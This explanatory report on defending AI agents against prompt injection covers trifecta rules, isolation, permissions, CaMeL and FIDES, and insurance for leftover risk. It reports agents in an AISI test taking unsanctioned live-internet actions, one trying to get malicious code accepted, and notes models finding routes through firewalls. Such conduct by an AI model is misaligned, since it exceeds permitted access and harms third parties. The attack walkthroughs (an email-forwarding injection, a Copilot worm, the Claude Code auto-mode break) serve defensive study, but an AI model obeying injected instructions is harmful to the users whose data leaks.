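Each part of the trifecta is broader than it sounds. An agent can send data out by loading an image from a web address or by showing the user a link to click. An email tool brings in untrusted content because anyone can write to the inbox. A single tool can supply all three parts. GitHub's connector for AI agents could read reports that strangers had filed on public projects, access private projects and publish changes.

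Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found flaws of this kind. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave, but the model could still follow malicious instructions. A customer who connects tools from several vendors can recreate the combination, and then no single vendor can fix it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

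- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent's actions to be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. The last property covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, which can do serious harm without sending any data out.

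Meta's example is an email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, or it could work in a test environment with no private data. It could also read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The law firm would probably need to restrict sending in this way, because strangers write to it every day. Hidden instructions would still reach the model, but it couldn't email client files to a stranger on its own.

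Both rules depend on the buyer classifying things correctly. For example, messages from a trusted sender are no longer trustworthy if an attacker takes over the sender's mailbox. Meta also warns that its rule doesn't prevent false information in the agent's answers, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

A rule that applies within a session can also miss instructions that persist after the session ends. Willison describes a worm that Håkon Måløy built for Copilot in Microsoft Word. Copilot read hidden instructions in a source document and copied them into the document it was drafting. That document could then infect the next one. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before the attack became public, but no fix covered every version of the attack. A firm that follows the Rule of Two should therefore treat anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

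### Isolation

A company can run a coding agent inside a container or virtual machine, a closed environment with its own files. A firewall outside that environment can restrict which addresses the agent contacts. According to Willison, Johann Rehberger recommended both, along with monitoring, after breaking Claude Code's auto mode. He also advised keeping home folders, cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other machines out of the agent's reach.

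With isolation, the malicious code in Rehberger's attack might still have run, but it would have found no credentials to steal and could have sent data only to addresses the company had approved.

This protection assumes that the isolation software has no exploitable flaw and that every service on the list is safe to allow. If the list includes a popular file-sharing service, the attacker can open an account there and have the agent upload files to it. Everything inside the container also remains exposed, including the code the agent is working on. An attacker could have the agent add a flaw to that code and wait for a developer to accept the change.

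In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access for a hacking evaluation, with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. One agent created a GitHub account and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Nobody had hijacked these agents, and an ordinary office agent is much less likely to behave this way. But a firewall that blocked the connection would have stopped these actions whatever the agents' reasons for them.

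Buyers should test the firewall as well as install it. Willison notes that the latest models have been astonishingly good at finding ways through firewalls when their instructions appear to come from a credible source. Isolation also makes the agent less convenient to use, because it can't fetch a new software package or look up a manual unless someone has allowed that address.

### Permissions, spending caps and reversible actions

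Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that logs in with an employee's account can open everything that employee can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent has authority to take. An agent summarising one contract for a paralegal needs only that contract, even if the paralegal needs the files of 50 clients.

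Progent, an open-source research system, applies this principle to every tool call. Its rules can, for example, allow a payment tool to pay only certain recipients. Ordinary software checks each call against the rules, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can update them during the task.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on an agent running a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack meant to trick the rule-writing model into allowing a harmful action, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. That low rate could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, because disguising the instructions may have made them less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe,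 which builds security tools on the same approach, but they do not present the result as proof.

Under attack, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller drop in task completion, at most 7 percentage points, when nobody was attacking. Their adapted attacks still succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker may be able to do harm using only the actions that the permissions allow.

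Spending caps are easier to reason about. If the payment system enforces a daily cap, then

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

A hijacked agent with a daily spending cap of £2,000 could lose up to £14,000 if the company checks its accounts weekly. Checking every day would reduce that to £2,000 without changing what the agent can do. The cap has to cover all the company's agents together, since ten agents with separate caps could lose ten times as much. The payment system also has to enforce the cap, because an attacker can persuade a model to ignore a cap in its instructions.

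A deployment can make some actions reversible. A bank can hold payments for a day, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. This works only if somebody checks the actions in time and the agent can't cancel the delay or permanently delete the files. It doesn't protect confidentiality, because nobody can make a client file secret again once an attacker has read it.

### CaMeL on one email task

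When an agent asks to send a message, ordinary permissions can't always distinguish an address the user typed from one an attacker planted in an email. Information-flow designs solve this by tracking where each piece of data came from. One of the best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

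1. A language model called the privileged model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the email and tags its contents as untrusted.
3. A second language model, the quarantined model, reads the email and looks for Bob's address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter tags the answer as untrusted because it came from the email.
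4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address against the user's security policy. If the policy lists it as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

Suppose the email also contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The privileged model never reads that text, so the program has no forwarding step. The quarantined model reads it but can't forward anything. The attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but the check in step 4 would catch an unknown one. An earlier design, Willison's Dual LLM, had the two models but didn't track data this way, so the reminder could have gone to the attacker.

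CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program, and that data can't reach a tool in a way the policy forbids. Both guarantees assume that the interpreter works correctly, the policy is right and the user's request is safe. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the system treats that text as trusted.

Several problems remain even when those assumptions hold. The attacker could substitute an address that is on the trusted list but wrong for this message, such as the opposing side's lawyer. The user could approve an unknown address without checking it carefully. If the task is to summarise the email, the attacker can also make the summary false, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent that. Its designers also demonstrated two indirect leaks, in which an attacker learns something from how the program behaves.

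According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under attack using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Someone also has to write and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to do this.

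### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft researchers. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan before any model has read the data, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time. It can look at untrusted data if it needs to, but it loses some of its powers when it does.

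FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter label. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it. If the model reads the text, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

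For the reminder to Bob, the policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. An address taken from an email would fail that check, much as an unknown address does in CaMeL. Neither design can avoid this problem, because the user has asked the agent to send the message to an address found in an email.

When the next step depends on what an email contains, FIDES lets the planning model ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer can't carry hidden instructions, so the policy may let the agent continue. But an attacker can still make the answer wrong and put a false meeting in the calendar. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

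In those tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when the policy checks were off and none when they were on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers rejected all three after examining them. They explain that the scoring can count as successes attacks that the policy blocked, messages that it permitted, and changes to text that didn't affect the agent's plan. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, and a badly written policy could produce the same result and still allow real harm.

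The formal guarantee covers direct flows of data, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails a supplier only when the bank balance is above £10,000, the supplier learns something about the balance. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so untrusted data can pass as trusted if someone forgets to label it. A buyer should ask for a default that treats unlabelled data as untrusted.

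The table lists some reported drawbacks of these designs. DRIFT limits an agent's tool calls to a plan based on the user's request and uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions.

| Design | Model and conditions | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3, under attack | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, no attack | 84% | 50% |
| DRIFT | Claude Haiku 4.5, no attack | 70.2% | 45.6% |
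| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B, under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The FIDES row is a simple average over AgentDojo's four kinds of work. Because the models and conditions differ, the table doesn't show which design reduces task completion the least. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences under the same conditions and found that CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Better models probably make the reduction smaller. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model that reasons before it acts.

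Most published tests of these designs use fixed attacks, which also made many filters look stronger than they were. Results from adaptive attacks are encouraging so far. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences, and argue that rewording an attack can't defeat CaMeL if CaMeL's policies are correct. DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement, did less well. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

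### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies one of these limits in a commercial product. OpenAI previewed it in February 2026 and was extending it to personal and small business accounts by June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that web browsing uses only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The mode also turns off file downloads, deep research and agent mode. It restricts the part of the trifecta that lets an attacker send data out. Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me."

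OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that even when the feature is on, hidden instructions in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the feature prevents data leaks, because connected apps or new techniques might provide another route.

Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app in a managed workspace, so an administrator has to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything if an attacker might see the result. For example, a law firm that turned on Lockdown Mode and then connected an app that posts to a public site could again let an injection leak its data. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so programmers who use it need separate protection.

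With agent mode off, the assistant is safer for reading and drafting but can no longer act on the web. This may be a very good trade for a firm that mostly wants summaries of confidential documents.

### When two layers fail together

Sellers often argue that an attack must beat several layers of defence, as Anthropic does for auto mode. The chance that two layers both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

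The second layer's failure rate on attacks that get past the first equals its ordinary failure rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a company uses a filter that screens incoming text and a model trained to ignore injections. A tester tries 900 plain commands and 100 attacks disguised as ordinary data, such as a line in an invoice.

| | Plain commands | Disguised attacks | Whole test |
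|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses the attack | 2% | 80% | 9.8% |
| Model follows the attack | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Both fail | 0.1% | 40% | 4.1% |

Both layers fail on 4.1% of attacks, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates (9.8% × 9.5%) gives only about 0.9%. The layers fail independently within each type of attack, but both fail more often on disguised attacks, which makes joint failures more common than the multiplication implies.

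An attacker who discovers this will send only disguised attacks and succeed 40% of the time. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92%, whereas a buyer who multiplied the published rates would have expected less than 5%.

AutoDojo, the adaptive test by Ma and colleagues, searches for joint failures by scoring each attack on whether it both gets past the filter and makes the agent act. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, so multiplying its failure rate by the model's would have given a joint failure rate of zero, but the adapted attacks reached 28.0%.

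Layers of defense can also interfere with each other. In a few runs of Rehberger's attack, auto mode's classifier allowed the malicious program to start. Claude then detected the program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command.

Adding a firewall to a filter helps more than adding a second filter, because a firewall doesn't process the text, so clever wording has no effect on it. But the firewall and filter can share a weakness. If an administrator sets both to trust a supplier's website, an attacker who takes over that site gets past both. Before accepting a failure rate calculated by multiplying the layers' individual rates, a buyer should ask the seller for a test in which the attacker tried to beat all the layers at once.

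### Is a limited agent still worth buying?

Companies buy agents to do work for them, and an agent that can't open files or send messages may not do enough of it. Researchers who design these limits accept that trade-off. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper by 11 such researchers, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

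How much usefulness is lost depends on the agent's tasks, however. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must read outside data to decide what to do next. Only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks required this, compared with about 43% of workplace messaging tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. A company can therefore keep much of an office agent's usefulness under strict limits, but may lose a large part of a payment agent's.

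The usual comparison also overstates how useful the unrestricted agent is. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that many real agents already stop to ask a person before doing anything consequential. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini could finish without asking. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model knows the security policy, finished 59.1%. By this measure, information-flow control made the agent more useful, because the software could show that many actions were safe and so didn't need a person's approval.

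Kolluri and colleagues tested their own design and assumed that users would catch any attack that reached them for approval. That assumption is generous, because people often approve dangerous commands. Prudentia also lets a user endorse a whole email instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email with ten tasks, this replaces ten approvals with one, which should reduce fatigue. But if the email is malicious, one careless approval could permit all ten actions.

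The law firm could divide the work between two agents. The first would read and sort incoming mail and draft replies, but it would have no access to client files and could not send anything. The second would work on one client's files at a time, following a partner's written instructions, with no outside connection and no access to incoming mail. A person would check the drafts and send them. This would be slower than using a single agent with full access, but it would still save the staff a lot of reading and writing.

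The firm would have to give up an agent that reads a stranger's email, finds the relevant client file and replies without anyone checking. If that is the main reason the partners want the agent, they must either accept some chance of a leak or keep a person in charge of sending replies.

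## Can insurance price and carry the remaining risk?

Insurance can cover some of the risk that remains once a company has limited what its agent can do. But insurers have very little data on prompt injection, and the specialist AI policies on sale in late 2026 usually pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

### How an actuary prices a risk

An actuary, who calculates an insurer's prices, starts with the expected loss:

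expected yearly loss = frequency × severity

Frequency is the expected number of losses in a year, and severity is the average cost of each one. Suppose an insurer expects 3% of law firms to suffer a leak through an AI agent each year, at an average cost of £400,000. The expected annual loss is £12,000 per firm. After adding its expenses, a profit and an allowance for uncertainty, the insurer might charge £20,000.

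The insurer adds the loading because the 3% could be wrong. If the true frequency is 5%, the expected loss is £20,000 and the insurer has nothing left for its expenses. Selling more policies evens out bad luck, since only some firms have a leak in any given year. It doesn't help if the 3% is too low, because the insurer has then undercharged every firm.

As data accumulate, the actuary gives more weight to a firm's own record. A standard formula is

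estimate = Z × firm's own frequency + (1 − Z) × average for similar firms

where Z = n/(n + K). Here n is the number of years of data, and K is larger when a single firm's results are mostly luck. If K is 20, three years without a leak give a Z of about 13% and lower the estimate from 3% to 2.6%. After 20 years without a leak, it would be 1.5%.

### Why a success rate is not a frequency

A published attack success rate gives the actuary neither of the two numbers. On the IPI benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The table applies that rate to three imaginary buyers, each facing attackers who make 15 attempts.

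| Buyer | Attackers a year | Successful attacks a year | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small charity | 2 | 0.04 | £5,000 | £200 |
| Accounting firm | 20 | 0.4 | £100,000 | £40,000 |
| Payments company | 200 | 4 | £2 million | £8 million |

The charity and the payments company use the same model, but their expected losses differ by a factor of 40,000. A product with ten times the attack success rate would raise each expected loss tenfold, which matters, but an insurer would learn more from knowing who the buyer is.

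The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, suggests ways to measure this exposure in its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response lists the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, the sensitivity of the records it can open, the outsiders it can contact and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. A buyer can measure most of these without running any attacks. Permissions and spending caps change these factors, so a buyer who limits its agent has a reasonable case for a lower premium.

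### What makes this risk hard to insure

Insurers often assess a new risk against nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI violated three of them and faced significant challenges on five more. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports these findings in its 2026 paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the paper, which recommends Fathom's scheme for verifying AI systems, so the paper's policy advice deserves more caution than its account of the market.

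Insurers have few recorded losses to work from. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, the organisers found that most answers rested on opinion instead of data, partly because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Known AI losses also vary enormously, with CSIS's examples running from the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Much of that range comes from counting very different events as AI losses. Losses from leaks through hijacked email agents would probably vary less, but an insurer that counted only those would have almost no cases to average.

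The products also change quickly, with popular agents getting a new model every few months. AIUC says a new model version, a revised system prompt, an added tool or a newly identified threat should each trigger a fresh assessment of the affected controls. If an insurer trusts only the data since the last major change, n in the credibility formula rarely reaches 1, and a customer's good record hardly affects its premium.

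Attackers also respond to costs and defences, which makes past frequency a weak guide. CSIS quotes William Altman of CyberCube, a cyber risk modelling company, as pointing out that ransomware once required a paid team, which limited how many victims were worth attacking. If AI does most of that work, small companies become worthwhile targets, and an insurer that relies on old claims will charge them too little.

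Many customers may suffer losses at the same time because they use the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers normally pay a few customers' losses from everybody's premiums, which stops working when everybody claims at once.

### The cyber insurance precedent

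Insurers had many of these problems with cyber risk. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers excluded digital losses from their general policies while a specialist market grew to cover them. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017, including those at Target and Equifax, gave actuaries claims to study. If AI insurance follows the same course, buyers may have to wait a long time for a mature market.

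Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. According to CSIS, they argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary losses, but losses that hit many policyholders at once are harder to insure.

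Insurers estimate simultaneous losses by imagining an event that affects many customers, such as the failure of a large cloud provider, and adding up the claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that insurers will probably start to model a flaw in a widely used AI platform the same way.

For example, imagine an insurer with 2,000 policies at £20,000 each, which brings in £40 million a year. Each policy has a £1 million limit, and 600 of the customers run agents on the same model. In the insurer's scenario, someone puts an injection in a popular software manual. A quarter of the 600 customers' agents read it, 40% of those follow it, and each resulting claim costs £400,000:

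600 × 25% × 40% × £400,000 = £24 million

The insurer could pay that out of one year's premiums. But if each of the 600 customers claimed the full £1 million, it would owe £600 million, or 15 years' premiums. The 25% and the 40% are guesses, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. An insurer that doesn't trust its guesses can lower its limits or pass some of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

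An insurer can also tighten its aggregation clauses, which set out when related losses count as one event. A law firm with a £1 million limit per event might assume it has £1 million of cover for each client affected. If one injection leaks the files of 50 clients and the losses count as one event, the firm has an average of £20,000 of cover per client.

CSIS seems to overstate the difference between AI and cyber failures. It argues that shared AI failures will be worse because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But the NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through many companies, and CSIS itself compares a defect in an AI model to the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike. The cyber insurance market survived both events, which is some reason to think insurers could absorb a shared AI failure of similar size.

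Private insurers have sometimes needed government help to cover larger disasters, such as nuclear accidents and terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report from AIUC and a group of insurers and researchers, argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. AIUC would benefit from such a market, so the 2030 date may be optimistic.

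### A few losses can make up most of the total

Most successful injections will probably do little damage, while a few could be ruinous. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large values account for much of the total. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Nobody has enough insurance claims to estimate α for prompt injection, so these numbers are only illustrative. With m at £10,000 and α at 1.2, half of all losses are below about £18,000, but the average is £60,000. One loss in 100 is above £464,000.

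The average loss within that worst 1%, called the expected shortfall at the 99% level, is about £2.8 million. This is six times the £464,000 threshold, so a risk owner who set aside £464,000 for a bad case would usually be far short when one occurred.

In this example, the worst 1% of losses make up 46% of the total cost. An insurer that has paid 50 claims has about a 60% chance of having seen none of those losses. Its average claim would then be around £32,000, and if it based its prices on that average, it would charge roughly half of what it needs.

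A policy limit protects the insurer from this problem by leaving it with the customer. With a £1 million limit and no deductible, the insurer would pay an average of about £40,000 per loss, or two thirds of the total, and the customer about £20,000. The customer's share comes entirely from the one loss in 250 that exceeds the limit, when the customer pays an average of £5 million. A risk owner who bought the policy to protect against ruin would still have most of that risk.

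### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That loss equals 100,000 losses of $63,000. Randall (2026) reports in *Binance hack* that the theft was blamed on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

The final cost is uncertain. Slashdot's *Binance Suffers Biggest Crypto Hack In History With $6.3 Billion Affected* (2026) cites an estimate from Binance's chief executive, Yi He, that roughly $3 billion of the assets had been frozen. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31, but any money it put in itself is still a loss to the company. Even if Binance recovers everything that was frozen, a $50 million AI policy would cover only about 1.5% of the rest.

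The cause is also open to dispute. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that, according to Binance, the attackers reached the devices of its wallet engineers with the help of a tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and the company's own AI tools. Only the last clearly involved AI, and it may not have been prompt injection, since an attacker with stolen credentials can also misuse an AI tool.

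If the Binance theft needed every one of those steps, each step caused the whole loss, and an actuary has to record either a $6.3 billion AI loss or none. For an insurer with 1,000 AI claims averaging $100,000, adding the theft would raise the average to about $6.4 million.

The same ambiguity could leave a victim without cover. An insurer whose policy excludes AI would emphasise the AI tool, while one that covers only AI failures would emphasise the fake job interviews. A third might point to North Korea and an exclusion for acts of war. After the NotPetya attack, insurers cited a war exclusion against the drug company Merck in a dispute over about $1.4 billion. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

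### What existing policies exclude

Many companies assume that their ordinary policies cover AI. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that, according to AIUC, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under conventional policies never designed for them. Insurers call this silent cover, because the wording neither includes nor excludes AI. A customer may be able to claim for a loss that the insurer never priced, but may have to go to court to get the money.

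Cyber policies are hard to apply to AI agents. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker. Coverage for prompt injection may be similarly uncertain. If an agent sends out a file because of instructions in a stranger's email, it has used its own valid login, and an insurer could argue that nobody gained unauthorised access.

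Insurers are now making some policies explicit about AI. In January 2026, three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies became available from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for US insurers. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to claims over a company's products and completed work.

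The wording is short and very broad. The CG 40 48 form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. An email agent clearly fits this definition, and the form contains no exception for agents hijacked by an attacker.

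General liability insurance was never the main cover for leaks or stolen money, so a buyer worried about either should look more closely at its other policies. W.R. Berkley's exclusion matters more here because the insurer designed it for policies covering directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that Berkley could invoke it even if someone suing the customer only alleged that AI was involved.

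These exclusions are spreading, though nobody has published a full count. CSIS says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) shows that some insurers have added them to policies, but AIG said it had no current plans to use the exclusions it had permission for. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

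Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions an insurer might refuse to cover a customer at all. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Both could be right, since exclusions make it easier for an insurer to sell a policy but leave the customer less sure what it covers.

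The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers narrow AI cover through definitions, endorsements and application questions as well as exclusions, so searching a policy for the word "exclusion" won't find every limit. If a company says on its application that it doesn't use AI agents, unaware that its accounts team uses one, the insurer may have a reason to refuse a claim.

Insurers still cover some AI risks. CSIS reproduces a Geneva Association table of 14 AI risks across eight kinds of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. Standalone cyber policies can cover privacy and security breaches involving AI. Cover for stolen financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most companies don't have. A firm whose agent can read client files and make payments may therefore need both policies.

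### What AI policies cover

A small market now sells explicit cover for AI failures, but the policies pay in different circumstances. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system performs worse. This suits a company whose mortgage-screening tool becomes less accurate, but it is a poor fit for prompt injection. An agent that leaks a file because of one email in 100,000 is still 99.999% accurate, so a policy with a 99% accuracy target would not pay.

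Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million for underperformance, false or inaccurate output and breaches of regulations. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI, so a buyer should check whether it also covers money stolen from the buyer's own account. AXA XL has added AI cover to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for users of services such as ChatGPT. That excludes most buyers who rely on published attack success rates.

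AIUC comes closest to insuring agents against prompt injection, offering up to $50 million in coverage. It requires customers to be certified under its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls including adversarial testing, monitoring for prompt injection attempts and safeguards against actions beyond the agent's authority. The standard also has controls for limiting which tools an agent can use, capping its transactions and recording its tool calls.

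AIUC insists that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a customer's configured system is under control. Testing the configured system has an advantage over most published benchmarks because it can include the buyer's own permissions and safeguards. But the controls in CompliancePoint's list require a company to have a testing programme and a monitoring system, which is different from showing that attacks succeed below a stated rate.

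In February 2026, the voice AI company ElevenLabs became the first to obtain a policy backed by the standard. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, including prompt injections. If 5,000 independent injection attempts had all failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.06%. But the simulations also cover privacy, safety and reliability, so the number of injection attempts may be far below 5,000, which would raise the bound.

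New sellers are still entering the market. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that watches every tool call could learn about losses much faster than one that sends a yearly questionnaire.

There appears to be no public record of an insurer paying a claim for prompt injection, although insurers rarely publish individual claims. Most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal. A buyer therefore can't learn from past cases how an insurer would interpret a policy's wording, and should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers a loss caused by instructions hidden in an email.

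### Would insurers produce better evidence than sellers?

An overly flattering success rate may win a seller customers, but an insurer that believes it will charge too little and have to pay the claims, so insurers have an incentive to find the true rate. Fortune (2025) describes how AIUC wants to use this incentive by running audits that try to make agents leak data or act dangerously, and by setting prices according to how safe the system is.

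Fire and car insurance are encouraging precedents. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still shape building rules in the United States. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

A quoted premium also gives the buyer information that a benchmark doesn't. If an insurer charges £20,000 for £1 million of cover and expects to make money, it must believe the yearly chance of a full £1 million loss is below 2%. A buyer could request prices with and without cover for prompt injection. The difference in price, or a refusal to quote, would indicate how seriously the insurer takes that risk.

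These prices are too crude for a very strict limit. A law firm that wants at most a 0.05% yearly chance of ruin would need an insurer to offer £1 million of cover for less than £500, and the insurer's administrative costs alone could exceed that.

Insurers are also slow to find out that a price is wrong. An insurer that sells 200 policies and assumes 1% of customers will claim each year expects two claims. If the true figure is 2%, it should get four on average, but if claims are independent, there is about a one in four chance that it gets two or fewer. After such a year, the insurer would have no reason to think its price was half what it should be. New models come out every few months, so the risk may have changed before the insurer has seen enough claims to correct the price.

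Competition can weaken the incentive further. CSIS describes a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow demands, and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks. An AI insurer that requires expensive adaptive testing could lose customers to one that requires only a completed form.

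The company that assesses an agent may not be the one that pays claims. Armilla is a managing general agent, which means it sells and underwrites policies on behalf of insurers, and its cover is backed by syndicates in the Lloyd's market. Such a business would suffer if its backers lost money and withdrew, but this gives it less reason to assess agents carefully than paying every claim itself would. An insurer that does pay claims has little financial reason to care about losses above the policy limit. If the limit is £1 million, it owes the same whether the customer loses £2 million or £200 million.

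Insurers are therefore likely to produce useful evidence about common, moderate losses before any about disasters. Their best contribution in the next few years may be independent tests of whole deployments, provided they publish the results or at least show them to the customer.

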